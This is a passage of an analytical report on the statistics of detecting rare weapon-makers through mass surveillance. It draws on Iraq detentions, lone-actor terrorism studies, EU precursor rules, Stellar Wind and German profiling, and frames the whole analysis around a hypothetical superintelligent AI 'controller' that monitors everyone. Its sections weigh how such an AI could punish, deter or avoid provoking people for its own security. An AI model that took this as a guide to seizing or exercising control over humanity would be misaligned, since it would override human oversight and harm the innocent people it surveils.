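When weapon-makers are rare, nearly all of f consists of false positives, so a tiny mistake about q makes the estimate badly wrong. In the example of shared errors, the true false-positive rate is about 1.01%. A controller that believed it was exactly 1% would calculate a base rate of 102 per million and conclude that the world had about 816,000 weapon-makers instead of 8,000.

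Further checks of the same kind would not expose the error, but searching the homes of a random sample of flagged people might. Until the error was found, the controller would think the resistance was a hundred times larger than it was, and might respond harshly enough to create a resistance of that size.

### Arrests by mistake

Coalition forces in Iraq seem to have falsely accused many people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2004) visited 14 places of detention there between March and November 2003. In a confidential report the following February, it wrote that certain Coalition intelligence officers estimated that troops had arrested between 70% and 90% of detainees by mistake. This figure is the officers' impression, not the ICRC's own count.

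Detainees said that soldiers usually came after dark, broke down doors and sometimes took every adult man in the house. Families often heard nothing for weeks or months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most ‘Arrested by Mistake’*, which drew on the full report, that report contained more than 250 allegations of mistreatment.

If the officers were right, between 10% and 30% of the arrests were correct. With Abizaid's upper figure for the base rate, the likelihood ratio was roughly 160 to 620. On these figures, the arrests were far more discriminating than the courtroom tools described earlier, which have ratios of about 2 to 6, yet most of the people arrested were innocent. The comparison is rough because troops also arrested people for reasons other than the insurgency.

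### When innocence stops being a protection

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains how mistakes like these could make new enemies. He calls violence selective when those who use it try to establish each person's guilt, and indiscriminate when they punish people for belonging to a family, village or nation. Selective violence can deter people from joining the resistance, because those who stay out are safe. Under indiscriminate violence, people who obey are still in danger, so joining the other side adds little risk.

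One of his examples is occupied Poland in the Second World War. German patrols seized people in the street whether or not they had obeyed the occupiers. Members of the resistance were sometimes safer than bystanders, because they had better identity papers, avoided patrols and had friends who would bribe officials to release them. Innocent people were less careful because they trusted the Germans to let them go once they had proved their innocence.

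Kalyvas adds that people respond to the kind of violence they perceive. A controller might investigate every suspect individually and still look indiscriminate if the neighbours see no connection between the people it takes away and the people who are guilty.

The same idea fits into the notation used so far. If the controller punishes everyone it flags, a weapon-maker suffers the penalty with probability s and an innocent person with probability q. The extra risk that someone takes on by making a weapon is

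s − q

which is the gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The base rate doesn't appear in it. A single check with a 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate leaves a gap of 98 points, so it could be a powerful deterrent even though only one flag in 10,000 is correct. Rarity ruins the flag as evidence, but it does nothing to reassure a person who is thinking of making a weapon.

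If the controller repeated the check every month and punished everyone it flagged, about 11% of innocent people would be punished within a year, assuming errors are independent. If it repeated the check every day, about 97% would be, and innocent people would then be almost as likely to be punished as weapon-makers.

Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argue that real wars often come close to this. They say that staying at home can be just as dangerous as fighting, whereas scholars usually assume that rebels struggle to recruit because everyone would share the benefits of victory but only fighters would run the risks. Part of their evidence comes from the Phoenix Program in Vietnam, a sophisticated campaign of targeted violence. They report that even there, the risk to people who stayed out of the insurgency approached the risk to those who joined.

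It is much less certain whether indiscriminate violence backfires overall. Kalyvas thinks the anecdotes strongly suggest that it does, but he calls the claim a conjecture because nobody has made controlled comparisons of how many people would have joined the rebels without the violence. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* describes research with findings on both sides. One study found that random artillery fire on Chechen villages reduced later attacks from those villages.

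### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested for backlash by checking whether insurgents in Iraq attacked more often in the week after Coalition forces killed civilians. They used weekly data on each of the country's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009, combining the Coalition's records of 168,730 insurgent attacks with a database of civilian deaths compiled mainly from press reports.

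Heavy fighting could cause both the deaths and the attacks, so Condra and Shapiro relied on chance to separate the effect of the deaths from that of the fighting. After accounting for how violent a district is, whether a stray bullet hits somebody depends largely on luck. The data fit this view: the number of attacks in a district correlated at 0.95 from one week to the next, while the number of civilians killed by the Coalition correlated at only 0.04.

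The first estimate came from a regression on week-to-week changes, in which each additional civilian killed predicted 0.0027 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week. The second compared districts whose attacks had followed a similar course over the previous five weeks. In that comparison, each death predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.24. At that rate, a typical incident with two deaths would lead to about 0.9 extra attacks in an average district of 277,238 people. The increase lasted between two and five weeks.

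Both estimates have the same direction, but one is about 60 times the other, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The effect also did not appear in the less urban half of the districts. A death in crossfire is a worse harm than most false alarms would cause, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to being searched or questioned by mistake.

Condra and Shapiro think civilians angered by the deaths stopped giving the Coalition information, which left existing insurgents freer to attack. They found that the increase in attacks came from shootings and roadside bombs, which a tip can foil. Rocket and mortar-style attacks, which insurgents can launch from a distance, did not increase. Condra and Shapiro don't claim that the deaths produced more insurgents. In this report's terms, the backlash lowered the Coalition's sensitivity and may not have changed the base rate.

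### How mistakes could recruit weapon-makers

Even a controller who cared nothing for innocent people might want to avoid provoking them. Suppose again that one person in a million is a weapon-maker, and that another 400 weapon-makers finish their work before each check. Suppose also that for every 100 innocent people the controller acts against, one friend or relative starts making a weapon. This rate is invented, because no study cited here measures it.

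| Controller acts after check | Weapon-makers missed | New weapon-makers, if errors are independent | Missed and new together | Missed and new together, if one innocent person in 10,000 always looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | about 800,000 | about 800,500 | about 808,500 |
| 2 | 943 | about 8,000 | about 8,900 | about 16,900 |
| 3 | 1,402 | about 80 | about 1,500 | about 9,500 |
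| 4 | 1,852 | about 1 | about 1,850 | about 9,900 |

Without backlash, a controller concerned only with its own security would act after the first check, when it has missed the fewest people. Backlash makes it better to wait for the third check, because acting after the first would leave the controller with a hundred times as many enemies as it started with.

Shared errors limit how much the controller can gain by waiting. In the last column, more than 8,000 new weapon-makers appear however long it waits, so even its best policy leaves more weapon-makers than there were at the beginning. To avoid this increase, the controller would have to find a better kind of check or respond more mildly to people who fail the existing ones.

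### Deterrence

Monitoring could also deter some people from trying to make weapons. Kalyvas traces the theory of deterrence to Jeremy Bentham, who held that people commit a crime when the profit exceeds the expected pain. Deterrence works only if people know about the threat of punishment and believe it. A controller that watches everyone and reliably catches those who break the rules would meet both conditions better than any police force.

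If deterrence cut the base rate from one per million to one per ten million, only 800 people in the world would be making weapons. Four independent checks would miss about 32 weapon-makers, down from 315. The final list would still include 80 innocent people, so the share of correct flags would fall from 99% to 91%, even though the controller would be safer.

The 800 who remained would not be a random sample of the original 8,000. Kalyvas cites research on killers who act in a rage and give no thought to punishment. Such people would be hard to deter but perhaps easy to catch. Others would carry on because they believed they could avoid detection, and some of them would succeed. If deterrence removed mainly the careless, the detector's sensitivity would be lower for those who remained.

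The monthly number of IED incidents in Iraq fell from about 2,800 in late 2006 to around 500 within a few years. The head of the counter-IED organization credited better security, better technology and operations against the networks that financed, built and planted the bombs. The decline doesn't show how much was due to deterrence, since arresting a bomb-maker also reduces the number of bombs. Politics also contributed, as many people in western Iraq turned against the insurgents from 2006 onwards. Condra and Shapiro note that analysts disagree about whether civilians lost patience with foreign fighters or local militias changed sides.

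A drop in street protest would be even weaker evidence. Protesters have to appear in public, so cameras threaten them directly. Weapon-makers already work out of sight, so a government could use street cameras to suppress protest without reducing the number of weapon-makers.

### From occupying armies to a superintelligent controller

A superintelligent controller would avoid much of the trouble that human occupiers had. The Coalition relied on tips and, if Condra and Shapiro are right, suffered when people stopped offering them. A controller with its own cameras and sensors would lose less when people withheld them. Occupiers have also been short of soldiers, but a superintelligent controller would have the equivalent of millions. Kalyvas mentions a part of Iraq the size of Vermont where only 300 troops ever left their base. He also quotes William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces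 in Vietnam. Westmoreland thought that troops stationed permanently in every district could have got to know people well enough to identify the guerrillas, but that this would have taken "literally millions of men".

It would also have no rival, so people would have no other army to join and little hope of winning. Kalyvas's argument about backlash applies to civil wars, where frightened people can join the other side, and he allows that random terror may work for a dictator. The lack of a rival should discourage people who would fight only if they had a realistic chance of victory, but not those who want revenge.

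Other differences could push the base rate above anything seen in Iraq. Occupying armies eventually go home, which gives people a reason to wait, whereas a controller might intend to stay for good. Some people may find rule by a machine intolerable however well it behaves. The backlash in Iraq was also uneven, and some districts showed none, but a controller using one detector everywhere could make the same mistake in every country at once, and everyone would know the controller was responsible.

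Whether false alarms drive people to make weapons would depend largely on how those people experience them. The detainees in Iraq lost months of their lives, and their families saw soldiers take them. If a controller responded to a flag only by rechecking someone's purchases, it could wrongly suspect millions of people without any of them noticing, which would give them no new reason to take up arms.

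## Whether weapon-makers can be told from innocent people in time

Most of the examples so far use an assumed sensitivity of 99%. How close a controller could get to that depends on how much evidence weapon-making leaves and how early the evidence appears. The nearest real data come from studies of lone-actor terrorists, who plan and carry out attacks by themselves. They ought to be among the hardest attackers to find, because they have no accomplices who could inform on them.

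### What lone attackers gave away

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no common profile. But the attacks were rarely sudden, and other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or plans. In 64% of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism.

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, looked more closely at 55 people in Europe and North America, most of them from the same set. They recorded 198 facts about each, mainly from press reports, court documents and biographies, with police files for five Dutch cases. Researchers in this field use "leakage" to mean revealing a motive or an ability to attack, on purpose or by accident.

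| Before the attack or arrest | Share of the 55 | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Told others about their extremist convictions | 86% | 7% |
| Gave others the idea that they were doing something suspicious and possibly violent | 58% | 7% |
| Said they wanted to commit some unspecified attack | about 33% | 11% |
| Revealed specific intentions | 26% | 7% |
| Took measures to keep the plot secret | 26% | 18% |
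| Were suspected of terrorism by the authorities | 27% | 11% |

The last row comes closest to a measured sensitivity. Ordinary police and intelligence agencies suspected about a quarter of these people while they were still preparing. The people around them noticed much more. British police analysts found the same in their case files on 49 lone actors, analysed in *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?* by Gill, Corner and colleagues. In 63% of those cases, someone who neither knew the plan nor sympathized with it had witnessed part of the preparation, such as a colleague who saw the person reading bomb-making manuals at work. A controller that heard and saw what colleagues and relatives do could probably have flagged far more than a quarter.

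There would also have been time to detect the attackers, since Schuurman and colleagues found that most parts of the preparation began months or even years before the attack. On average, attackers started to talk about their convictions and intentions years ahead, and those who threatened their targets did so about five months ahead.

These durations are probably too long, because Schuurman and colleagues used the earliest likely date when a source gave a range. They also call their timeline suggestive. The order of events matters more. Leakage usually came before most of the practical preparation, so the earliest warnings concern people who had not yet made anything and were not yet weapon-makers on the definition used here. Some people who make similar statements never become weapon-makers.

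People can also acquire a weapon too early for it to be a useful warning. Of the lone actors' explosives, 71% were made with violence in mind, but only 47% of their firearms were acquired for the attack. Many of the others had owned guns for hunting, sport or unrelated crime. A controller learns little from seeing someone buy a rifle if the buyer only wants to use it on people three years later. A controller that bans the weapon outright does better, because possession is then an offence whatever the owner intends.

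### Samples that leave out the innocent and the careful

All 55 people in this sample either attacked (74%) or were arrested at an advanced stage. It omits anyone who gave up, and anyone who built a bomb, told nobody and never used it.

The sample also favours people who left a lot of evidence, such as attackers who told many others about their plans. Schuurman and colleagues ranked the 119 earlier cases by how much was known about the preparations, kept the 43 best documented and added 12 others that also seemed well documented. One researcher coded all the cases, and nobody formally checked whether someone else would have coded them the same way.

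A study of 120 European lone actors by the British defence think tank RUSI (2016) found leakage in only 46% of cases and a change in behaviour in 34%. The change was much more common among religiously inspired attackers (50%) than among right-wing ones (15%). Definitions of leakage differ between the studies, so the choice of cases can't explain all of the gap between 46% and 86%. The gap still shows how uncertain the sensitivity is, even for people the police have already identified.

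Warnings also look clearer in hindsight, because investigators read an attacker's old messages already knowing about the attack. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) applied an 18-item checklist of warning signs to the man who committed the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, and found 13 of the signs (72%). That is useful for understanding the case, but a controller also needs a number that is missing here, which is how many people show 13 of the signs and never hurt anyone.

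Very few studies try to count such people. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 50 empirical articles on violent extremism, only six of which had a control group. Without a control group, a study can estimate sensitivity but not the false-positive rate.

### How often innocent people do the same things

Clemmow and colleagues tried to fill this gap by asking 2,108 members of the public in Britain, the United States and Western Europe about the behaviour that researchers had recorded for 125 lone-actor terrorists.

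People may not admit to such things, so the survey tested an indirect method. One group saw a list of harmless statements and reported only how many were true of them. Another group saw the same list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages should equal the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. The method failed badly, giving impossible negative shares for 17 of the 25 sensitive items, including −40% for online contact with extremists. Clemmow and colleagues therefore relied on the 706 people who had answered the sensitive questions directly.

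Many of them admitted to things that look alarming in a terrorist's file. About one in eight had expressed a desire to hurt others, and one in five had looked at extremist propaganda. The table gives rough likelihood ratios based on these answers and the British police data.

| Behaviour | Lone actors in British police files | General public | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 73.5% | 12.8% | 5.7 | 2.5 |
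| Met extremists face to face | 51% | 7.2% | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Had contact with extremists online | 59.2% | 10.9% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Read extremist propaganda | 87.8% | 19.6% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Read about other lone-actor terrorists | 28.6% | 18.7% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The comparison is crude because the two studies worded the items differently, and one used police files while the other used people's own reports. The survey drew on a paid online panel that doesn't represent the population, and any respondents who hid embarrassing answers made the ratios look higher than they are. Still, most of the ratios are about as low as those of the courtroom tools, and I expect better measurement to move them by a factor of two or three, which is one or two bits.

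Weak pieces of evidence can be much stronger in combination. If the five items were independent, matching all of them would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,500, or 10.6 bits. At a base rate of one per million, a person who matched all five would have about one chance in 660 of being a weapon-maker. The true chance is lower because the items are not independent. For example, people who meet extremists also tend to read what extremists write.

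Schuurman and colleagues suggest requiring signs of both motive and capability, because many people make threats but few acquire the means to carry them out. In the survey, 3.3% of people had access to a stockpile of weapons. If access were unrelated to wanting to hurt others, 0.42% of people would show both signs. That would be 34 million people worldwide, though a Western survey is weak evidence about the rest of the world. Even if all 8,000 weapon-makers were among them, only about one in 4,200 would be a weapon-maker. Requiring both signs is reasonable for a first stage of screening, but the controller needs much stronger evidence for later stages.

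Physical evidence is the most obvious way to tell weapon-makers from innocent people. Police found bomb-making manuals at the homes of 71% of the British lone actors. For a manual alone to make it even odds that its owner is a weapon-maker, fewer than one innocent person in 1.4 million could own one, and more than that probably do out of curiosity alone. A half-built bomb is much stronger evidence, since hardly any innocent person has one.

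### Reports from people who sell chemicals

Buying materials is the stage between talking about a bomb and having one half-built. The European Union has a reporting system for this stage, with rules that cover explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) lists some chemicals that the general public can't freely buy and others that remain on sale but that sellers must watch. A seller who finds a transaction suspicious has 24 hours to report it to a national contact point, usually a police unit. Sellers must also report significant thefts and disappearances. Countries can ban the public from having the restricted chemicals or license some of them. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), France bans them, Sweden licenses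 four and Portugal licenses one.

The shopkeeper is therefore the detector, and the police follow up. Restricting sales also makes a purchase stronger evidence. Suppose 1% of innocent people buy a certain product in a year, and a licence requirement cuts that to one in 10,000. If weapon-makers still try to buy it as often as before, the likelihood ratio of a purchase rises a hundredfold, which adds 6.6 bits of evidence. The controller gains this evidence by restricting what innocent people can buy, which is a partial return to removing industry.

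An earlier regulation with similar rules came into force in 2013. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) states that fewer of these chemicals had since been on sale to the public, and that national authorities had received more reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances. But people were still using the chemicals to make bombs. Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019.

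A rise in reports is hard to interpret because sellers may be noticing more dangerous customers, or may have become nervous and started reporting more harmless ones. Estimating the system's positive predictive value would require counting how many reports led to a person making explosives. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it also requires the number of bomb-makers who bought their materials without arousing suspicion, and most of those are discovered only after an attack or during an unrelated search.

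The European Commission has been evaluating the current rules. It held a public consultation from March to June 2025 on their effectiveness, costs and impact on fundamental rights (*Marketing and use of explosives precursors*). In November 2025 it said the evaluation was still in progress. The Commission plans to propose revised rules in 2026, according to its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025).

### A name on a Norwegian customs list

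In July 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb and guns. Schuurman and colleagues describe him as patient, careful about security and unusually good at not giving away his plans. Monitoring his conversations might have produced little, but his purchases did attract notice.

Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, reported in 2012 that customs officers had sent the Police Security Service a list of people in Norway who had dealt with a foreign chemicals supplier. The service received the list in December 2010, seven months before Breivik's attack. His name was one of a few dozen, and nobody followed it up in time. The inquiry concluded that the service could have become aware of him before the attack if it had used better working methods, but that there were no grounds for saying the service could and should have prevented the attack.

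Suppose the list had 50 names, one of them right. In a country of about 4.9 million people, the 49 wrong names give a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 100,000, or nearly 17 bits. That makes the list slightly better than Hank Asher's list of possible hijackers, and unlike Asher's, it existed before the attack.

The case supports those who trust follow-up investigations. The list had only fifty names, compared with 27 million alarms a day, and a small team could have looked into all of them. A controller with unlimited investigators would very likely have done so.

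But people know about this list because Breivik was on it. If customs services had produced 100 such lists over the years and the other 99 contained no attackers, only one name in 5,000 would have been an attacker's. A single visit in December 2010 might also have missed him. Breivik didn't make the bomb until the following spring and summer, so an officer might have seen a man with a small legal purchase and closed the file. Watching him until July would very likely have worked, but the controller would have had to watch the other 49 people for those seven months too.

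### Checking printers and sewers

A controller could also build the detector into the tool. The printer laws of New York and California, described at the beginning, would do this for firearm parts. Software that checks each file before printing acts before the part exists, so deadlines are not a problem, but it may reject harmless parts that look like firearm parts.

The harm from a false match depends on what happens next. If 1,000 of a billion print jobs a year were for gun parts, software that caught 90% of them and wrongly rejected one harmless job in 10,000 would block 900 gun parts and about 100,000 other objects. Many people would accept that if a rejection only meant redrawing a bracket. But if each rejection led to a police visit, more than 99% of the visits would be to innocent people. A person who designs pipe fittings for a living would also be rejected repeatedly for the same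 innocent reason.

Researchers in two EU-funded projects, EMPHASIS and SYSTEM, worked on sensors that could detect traces of bomb-making in a city's air or waste water. Such sensors don't require monitoring inside anyone's home, but an alarm points to an area rather than a person.

If each sensor covered an area of 1,000 people, 8 million sensors would cover the world. At one weapon-maker per million people, about one area in 1,000 would contain one. With the sensitivity and false-positive rate of the running example, the sensors would raise about 7,900 correct alarms and 80,000 false ones. About 9% of alarms would be correct, compared with 0.01% for checks on individuals, but each alarm would cover 1,000 people. About 88 million people would live in the areas with alarms, and one in 11,000 of them would be a weapon-maker, which is no better than when the controller checked individuals.

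The controller gains a cheap and fairly unintrusive first stage, and can then place sensors further up the pipes to narrow each area down. This works if false alarms are random. If they come from a laboratory or factory that legitimately discharges similar traces, tracing them will lead to an innocent address every time.

### What happens when weapon-makers adapt

Most of the lone actors in these studies lived where hardly anyone was watching them, and only about a quarter tried to keep their plots secret. People who knew that a controller was listening to everything would presumably be more careful, so leakage rates from free societies are a poor guide to what it would hear.

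*Insurgent Learning*, by Trebbi, Weese, Wright and Shaver, compared a model of how rebels learn with declassified military records from Afghanistan, and found signs that insurgents adapted to the measures taken against their roadside bombs. The insurgents could see which bombs went off and share what they learned, an advantage a lone weapon-maker would lack. Under a controller, the people who get caught disappear and can't tell others why. But if the controller visibly searches innocent people by mistake, they can tell others what happened, which reveals what sets the detector off.

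The effect on the numbers depends on how adaptation is spread. Suppose first that a share *m* of weapon-makers manage to look exactly like innocent people, while the rest change nothing. The detector flags the imitators only at the false-positive rate, so

new likelihood ratio = (1 − m) × s/q + m

where s and q are the sensitivity and false-positive rate for weapon-makers who don't imitate. With the detector from the running example, this gives:

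| Share who imitate innocent people | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Weapon-makers missed, out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99 | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 10.8% | 10.8 | about 7,140 |
| All | 1% | 1 | 7,920 |

When half of the weapon-makers imitate innocent people, a flag is only one bit weaker as evidence, but the controller misses 50 times as many weapon-makers. The controller might not notice, because the people it catches look the same as before.

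Small changes in behaviour by every weapon-maker can also ruin a method that depends on combining weak signs. In the earlier example, ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, brought the odds to about even. If adaptation halves each ratio to 2, the combined ratio is only 1,024, and the chance that the person is a weapon-maker falls from one in two to about one in 1,000.

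The controller also can't gain much by treating unusual caution as suspicious. If weapon-makers never said they wanted to hurt anyone, while 12.8% of innocent people did, silence would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.15, because 87.2% of innocent people would be silent too.

Weapon-makers can imitate innocent people only up to a point. A weapon-maker loses nothing by keeping quiet, but one who copies a pump-maker exactly will make a pump, so the materials, the work or the finished object has to differ at some stage. Adaptation should therefore hurt a controller that listens to conversations much more than one that can inspect workshops. It also tends to shift the remaining evidence later, closer to when the weapon is nearly finished.

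Schuurman and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the people they studied were careless and could have been found, but that the few who took security seriously, such as Breivik and the American bomber Ted Kaczynski, were among the most dangerous. Detecting 90% of weapon-makers is less useful if the undetected 10% can do most of the damage.

### What a superintelligence could add

Much of the evidence about lone actors existed before their attacks, but it was scattered among people who each knew a little. One person heard a threat, another saw a manual, and a shop had a record of a sale. Schuurman and colleagues cite research on American terrorism that found authorities registered an average of only 2.3 preparatory activities before each incident. A superintelligent controller could combine this evidence as it appeared, and it could probably tell a joke from a threat better than a keyword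 search can.

Monitoring would also pick up similar reports about innocent people. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 7.8% of people had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and 22.6% knew of someone with an extremist ideology. Many such reports would describe the same angry acquaintance, so linking them would add little information.

A more promising idea is to compare people with their own past instead of with the average person. A chemist who has kept a laboratory at home for twenty years is unusual but hasn't changed. Detailed models of individuals could clear many people a population-wide detector flags at every stage, and this might be the best remedy for shared errors. But people also change for innocent reasons. If 34% of weapon-makers showed a change in behaviour, as in the RUSI study, a likelihood ratio of 100 would require that no more than about one innocent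 person in 300 show a similar change over the same period. New jobs, hobbies, illnesses and divorces are much more common than that, so the model would have to distinguish between kinds of change.

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) describes the best-known test of how far data can predict individual lives, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organizers, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

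The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Thousands of extra variables and machine learning made them only slightly better than the predictions of a simple model with four variables.

This result is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone could find weapon-makers in existing records. But it doesn't show that lives are unpredictable to an observer who sees everything. The families answered surveys years apart, and the teams had only a few thousand cases to learn from and used the methods of their time. A controller that continuously observed billions of people would have far more data.

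The Fragile Families teams also had to forecast events up to six years ahead, whereas a controller mostly needs to recognize what somebody is doing now. Some causes of an attack don't exist until shortly before it. Schuurman and colleagues found that a trigger event, such as a personal setback, preceded the planning in 44% of their cases, and records from earlier years could not contain it. If a weapon takes a year to build, the controller can wait for the trigger and then watch the weapon being built. If it takes an afternoon, the controller has to forecast who will start, and the Fragile Families results become much more relevant.

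## What happened when real systems followed up their alarms

Governments have screened large populations for terrorists, wanted criminals and smuggled weapons, and some have published the results. The programmes differ mainly in how much they followed up each flag. After 2001, American agents investigated tips that almost never produced anything useful. European police units check every match by hand, and the authorities in Xinjiang could detain most of the people flagged by their computers within days. Intelligence agencies may have kept some successes secret. All of these programmes relied on human investigators or fairly simple software, so a superintelligent controller could do better than any of them.

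### Tips from wiretaps and phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, began a secret programme code-named Stellar Wind. It tapped calls and emails without warrants, collected records of them in bulk, and sent tips to the FBI. Congress required the inspectors general of five agencies to review the programme (Inspectors General, 2009), and the government released parts of their report in 2015 after The New York Times sued.

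The FBI measured the value of the tips twice, according to Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless*. In 2004 it took a sample and found that 1.2% of the tips since 2001 had made a "significant contribution", which meant helping to identify a terrorist, deport a terrorism suspect or develop an informant. Two years later it reviewed every lead from the wiretapping part of the programme between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful.

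A success rate of 1.2%, or one useful tip in 83, would be impressive for a search of the whole population. If every useful tip had identified a terrorist, and America had 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, as Rudmin assumed, a tip would have had a likelihood ratio of about 3,600, or nearly 12 bits. This estimate is too high, because deporting a suspect or recruiting an informant is not the same as finding a plotter. The NSA also often started from phone numbers it had already linked to terrorists, so the base rate among the people it looked at was higher than in the country as a whole. Still, an agency with unlimited investigators could easily handle 82 wasted inquiries for each useful one. The second review is more discouraging for such an agency, because no amount of follow-up helps if none of the leads is any good.

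Some of the failure was organizational. Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015) reports that the inspectors found secrecy had made the programme less effective, and that many intelligence officials later struggled to name an attack it had stopped. FBI officials still called it useful, according to the local news site GantNews. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told the inspectors that an intelligence programme's value is very hard to measure unless someone tags its leads and follows them through each investigation, according to notes on the report by the national security blog emptywheel. The FBI had not done this, so its reviewers may have overlooked some successes. A controller could tag every flag from the start.

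The bulk phone records programme, which the NSA continued under a different law, is less likely to have had hidden successes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on it in January 2014. *Recommendations to Reform Foreign Intelligence Programs* (Medine, 2014), the chairman's testimony to Congress, describes the board as an independent agency that weighs counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties. The board's members had classified briefings and documents, but could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In only one case had phone records arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. He had sent money to a foreign group, was not planning an attack, and might have come to the FBI's attention anyway.

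The NSA kept records of a large share of American calls, but its analysts searched them by starting from a suspicious "seed" number and looking at which numbers it had called. In 2012 they used about 300 seeds. This method resembles what Jonas and Harper recommended. The board's finding suggests that the government gained little by also holding everyone else's records, since it could obtain a suspect's records with an ordinary order. A separate group advising the president reached the same conclusion.

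Tracing phone contacts also quickly becomes less useful with each step away from the starting number. If each number has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, one starting number leads to 75 numbers after one step, 5,625 after two and about 420,000 after three, by which point the people reached are nearly a random sample of the public.

### Germany's search for sleepers

Several of the September 11 plotters had lived in Germany, so after the attacks the German police ran a nationwide computer search for "sleepers", terrorists who live quietly until they are needed. The police drew up a profile of Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain mainly Muslim countries. They then collected records from universities, residents' registers and the register of foreigners. The figures come from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4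 April 2006*.

In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, these bodies handed over about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched the profile. The state reported that it had deleted the rest by December 2001. Nationwide, state police forces sent more than 31,988 matching records to the federal police, who compared them with other lists, such as holders of pilot licences and people with security clearance for nuclear sites. Evaluating the results took 18 months, according to *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Rasterfahndung*, from the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union. By 2006 the search had not identified any sleepers, and prosecutors had not charged anyone in the profiled group on evidence from it.

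The profile was weak evidence. North Rhine-Westphalia had about 18 million people, so the 11,004 matches were 0.06% of the population. Even if the profile had fitted every sleeper, its likelihood ratio could not have been much above 1,600. If the state had one sleeper per million people, or 18 in total, and all of them matched, about one match in 600 would have been a sleeper. The follow-up would have needed to supply about nine more bits of evidence to reach even odds. More lists of licences and clearances were unlikely to provide that, because a flying student and a sleeper who has learned to fly may both hold a pilot's licence.

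Even with unlimited follow-up, police could not have distinguished a sleeper who did nothing until called upon from other students. The Norwegian customs list that included Breivik was more promising because he had already started buying materials.

It is also possible that the search found no sleepers because there were none. If there were n sleepers, and the whole process had a chance s of finding each one independently, the probability of finding nobody was

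(1 − s)ⁿ

If there had been ten sleepers and the police had a 50% chance of finding each, they would have found none about once in 1,000 tries, compared with 60% of the time if the chance were 5%. Finding nobody is therefore good evidence that there is nobody to find only if the search is known to work. The same applies to former NSA director Michael Hayden's argument to the inspectors general that Stellar Wind had helped to show that terrorist cells were less embedded in America than people had feared. A controller could use that argument only if it knew how sensitive its monitoring was, perhaps from planted test cases.

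A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the search, and the court ruled in his favour. It held that the police may run such a search only if facts point to a specific danger, such as an attack in preparation, and that the general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not enough. It accepted that a search can be suitable even if it affects a great many people and produces useful intelligence in comparatively few cases. Requiring a specific danger also makes statistical sense, because evidence of an actual plot raises the base rate before the search begins.

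### Airline passengers

Airlines flying into or out of the European Union send their booking data to a national police unit a day or two before departure. Software compares the data, known as passenger name records or PNR, with lists of wanted people and objects. It also looks for patterns associated with crime, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip. A staff member must review every match before anyone acts on it.

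Two-stage screening of air passenger data is routine, and several governments have published figures on it. European Commission (2020) gives percentages for the whole EU. The German government gave its figures in two replies to members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* reports Austria's first results and comes from epicenter.works, a digital rights group that opposes the system.

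| Where and when | Screened | Flagged by software | Confirmed by staff | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | not given | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | not given | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Austria, early 2019 | 7.6 million records | about 0.5% to 0.7% | 51 cases | about 0.1% |
| Germany, 2024 | 153.7 million passengers | 0.14% | 0.06% | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 176.9 million passengers | 0.14% | 0.06% | 41% |

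The German figures count frequent flyers more than once. The number of Austrian flags is estimated from an average of 490 a day over two and a half to three and a half months.

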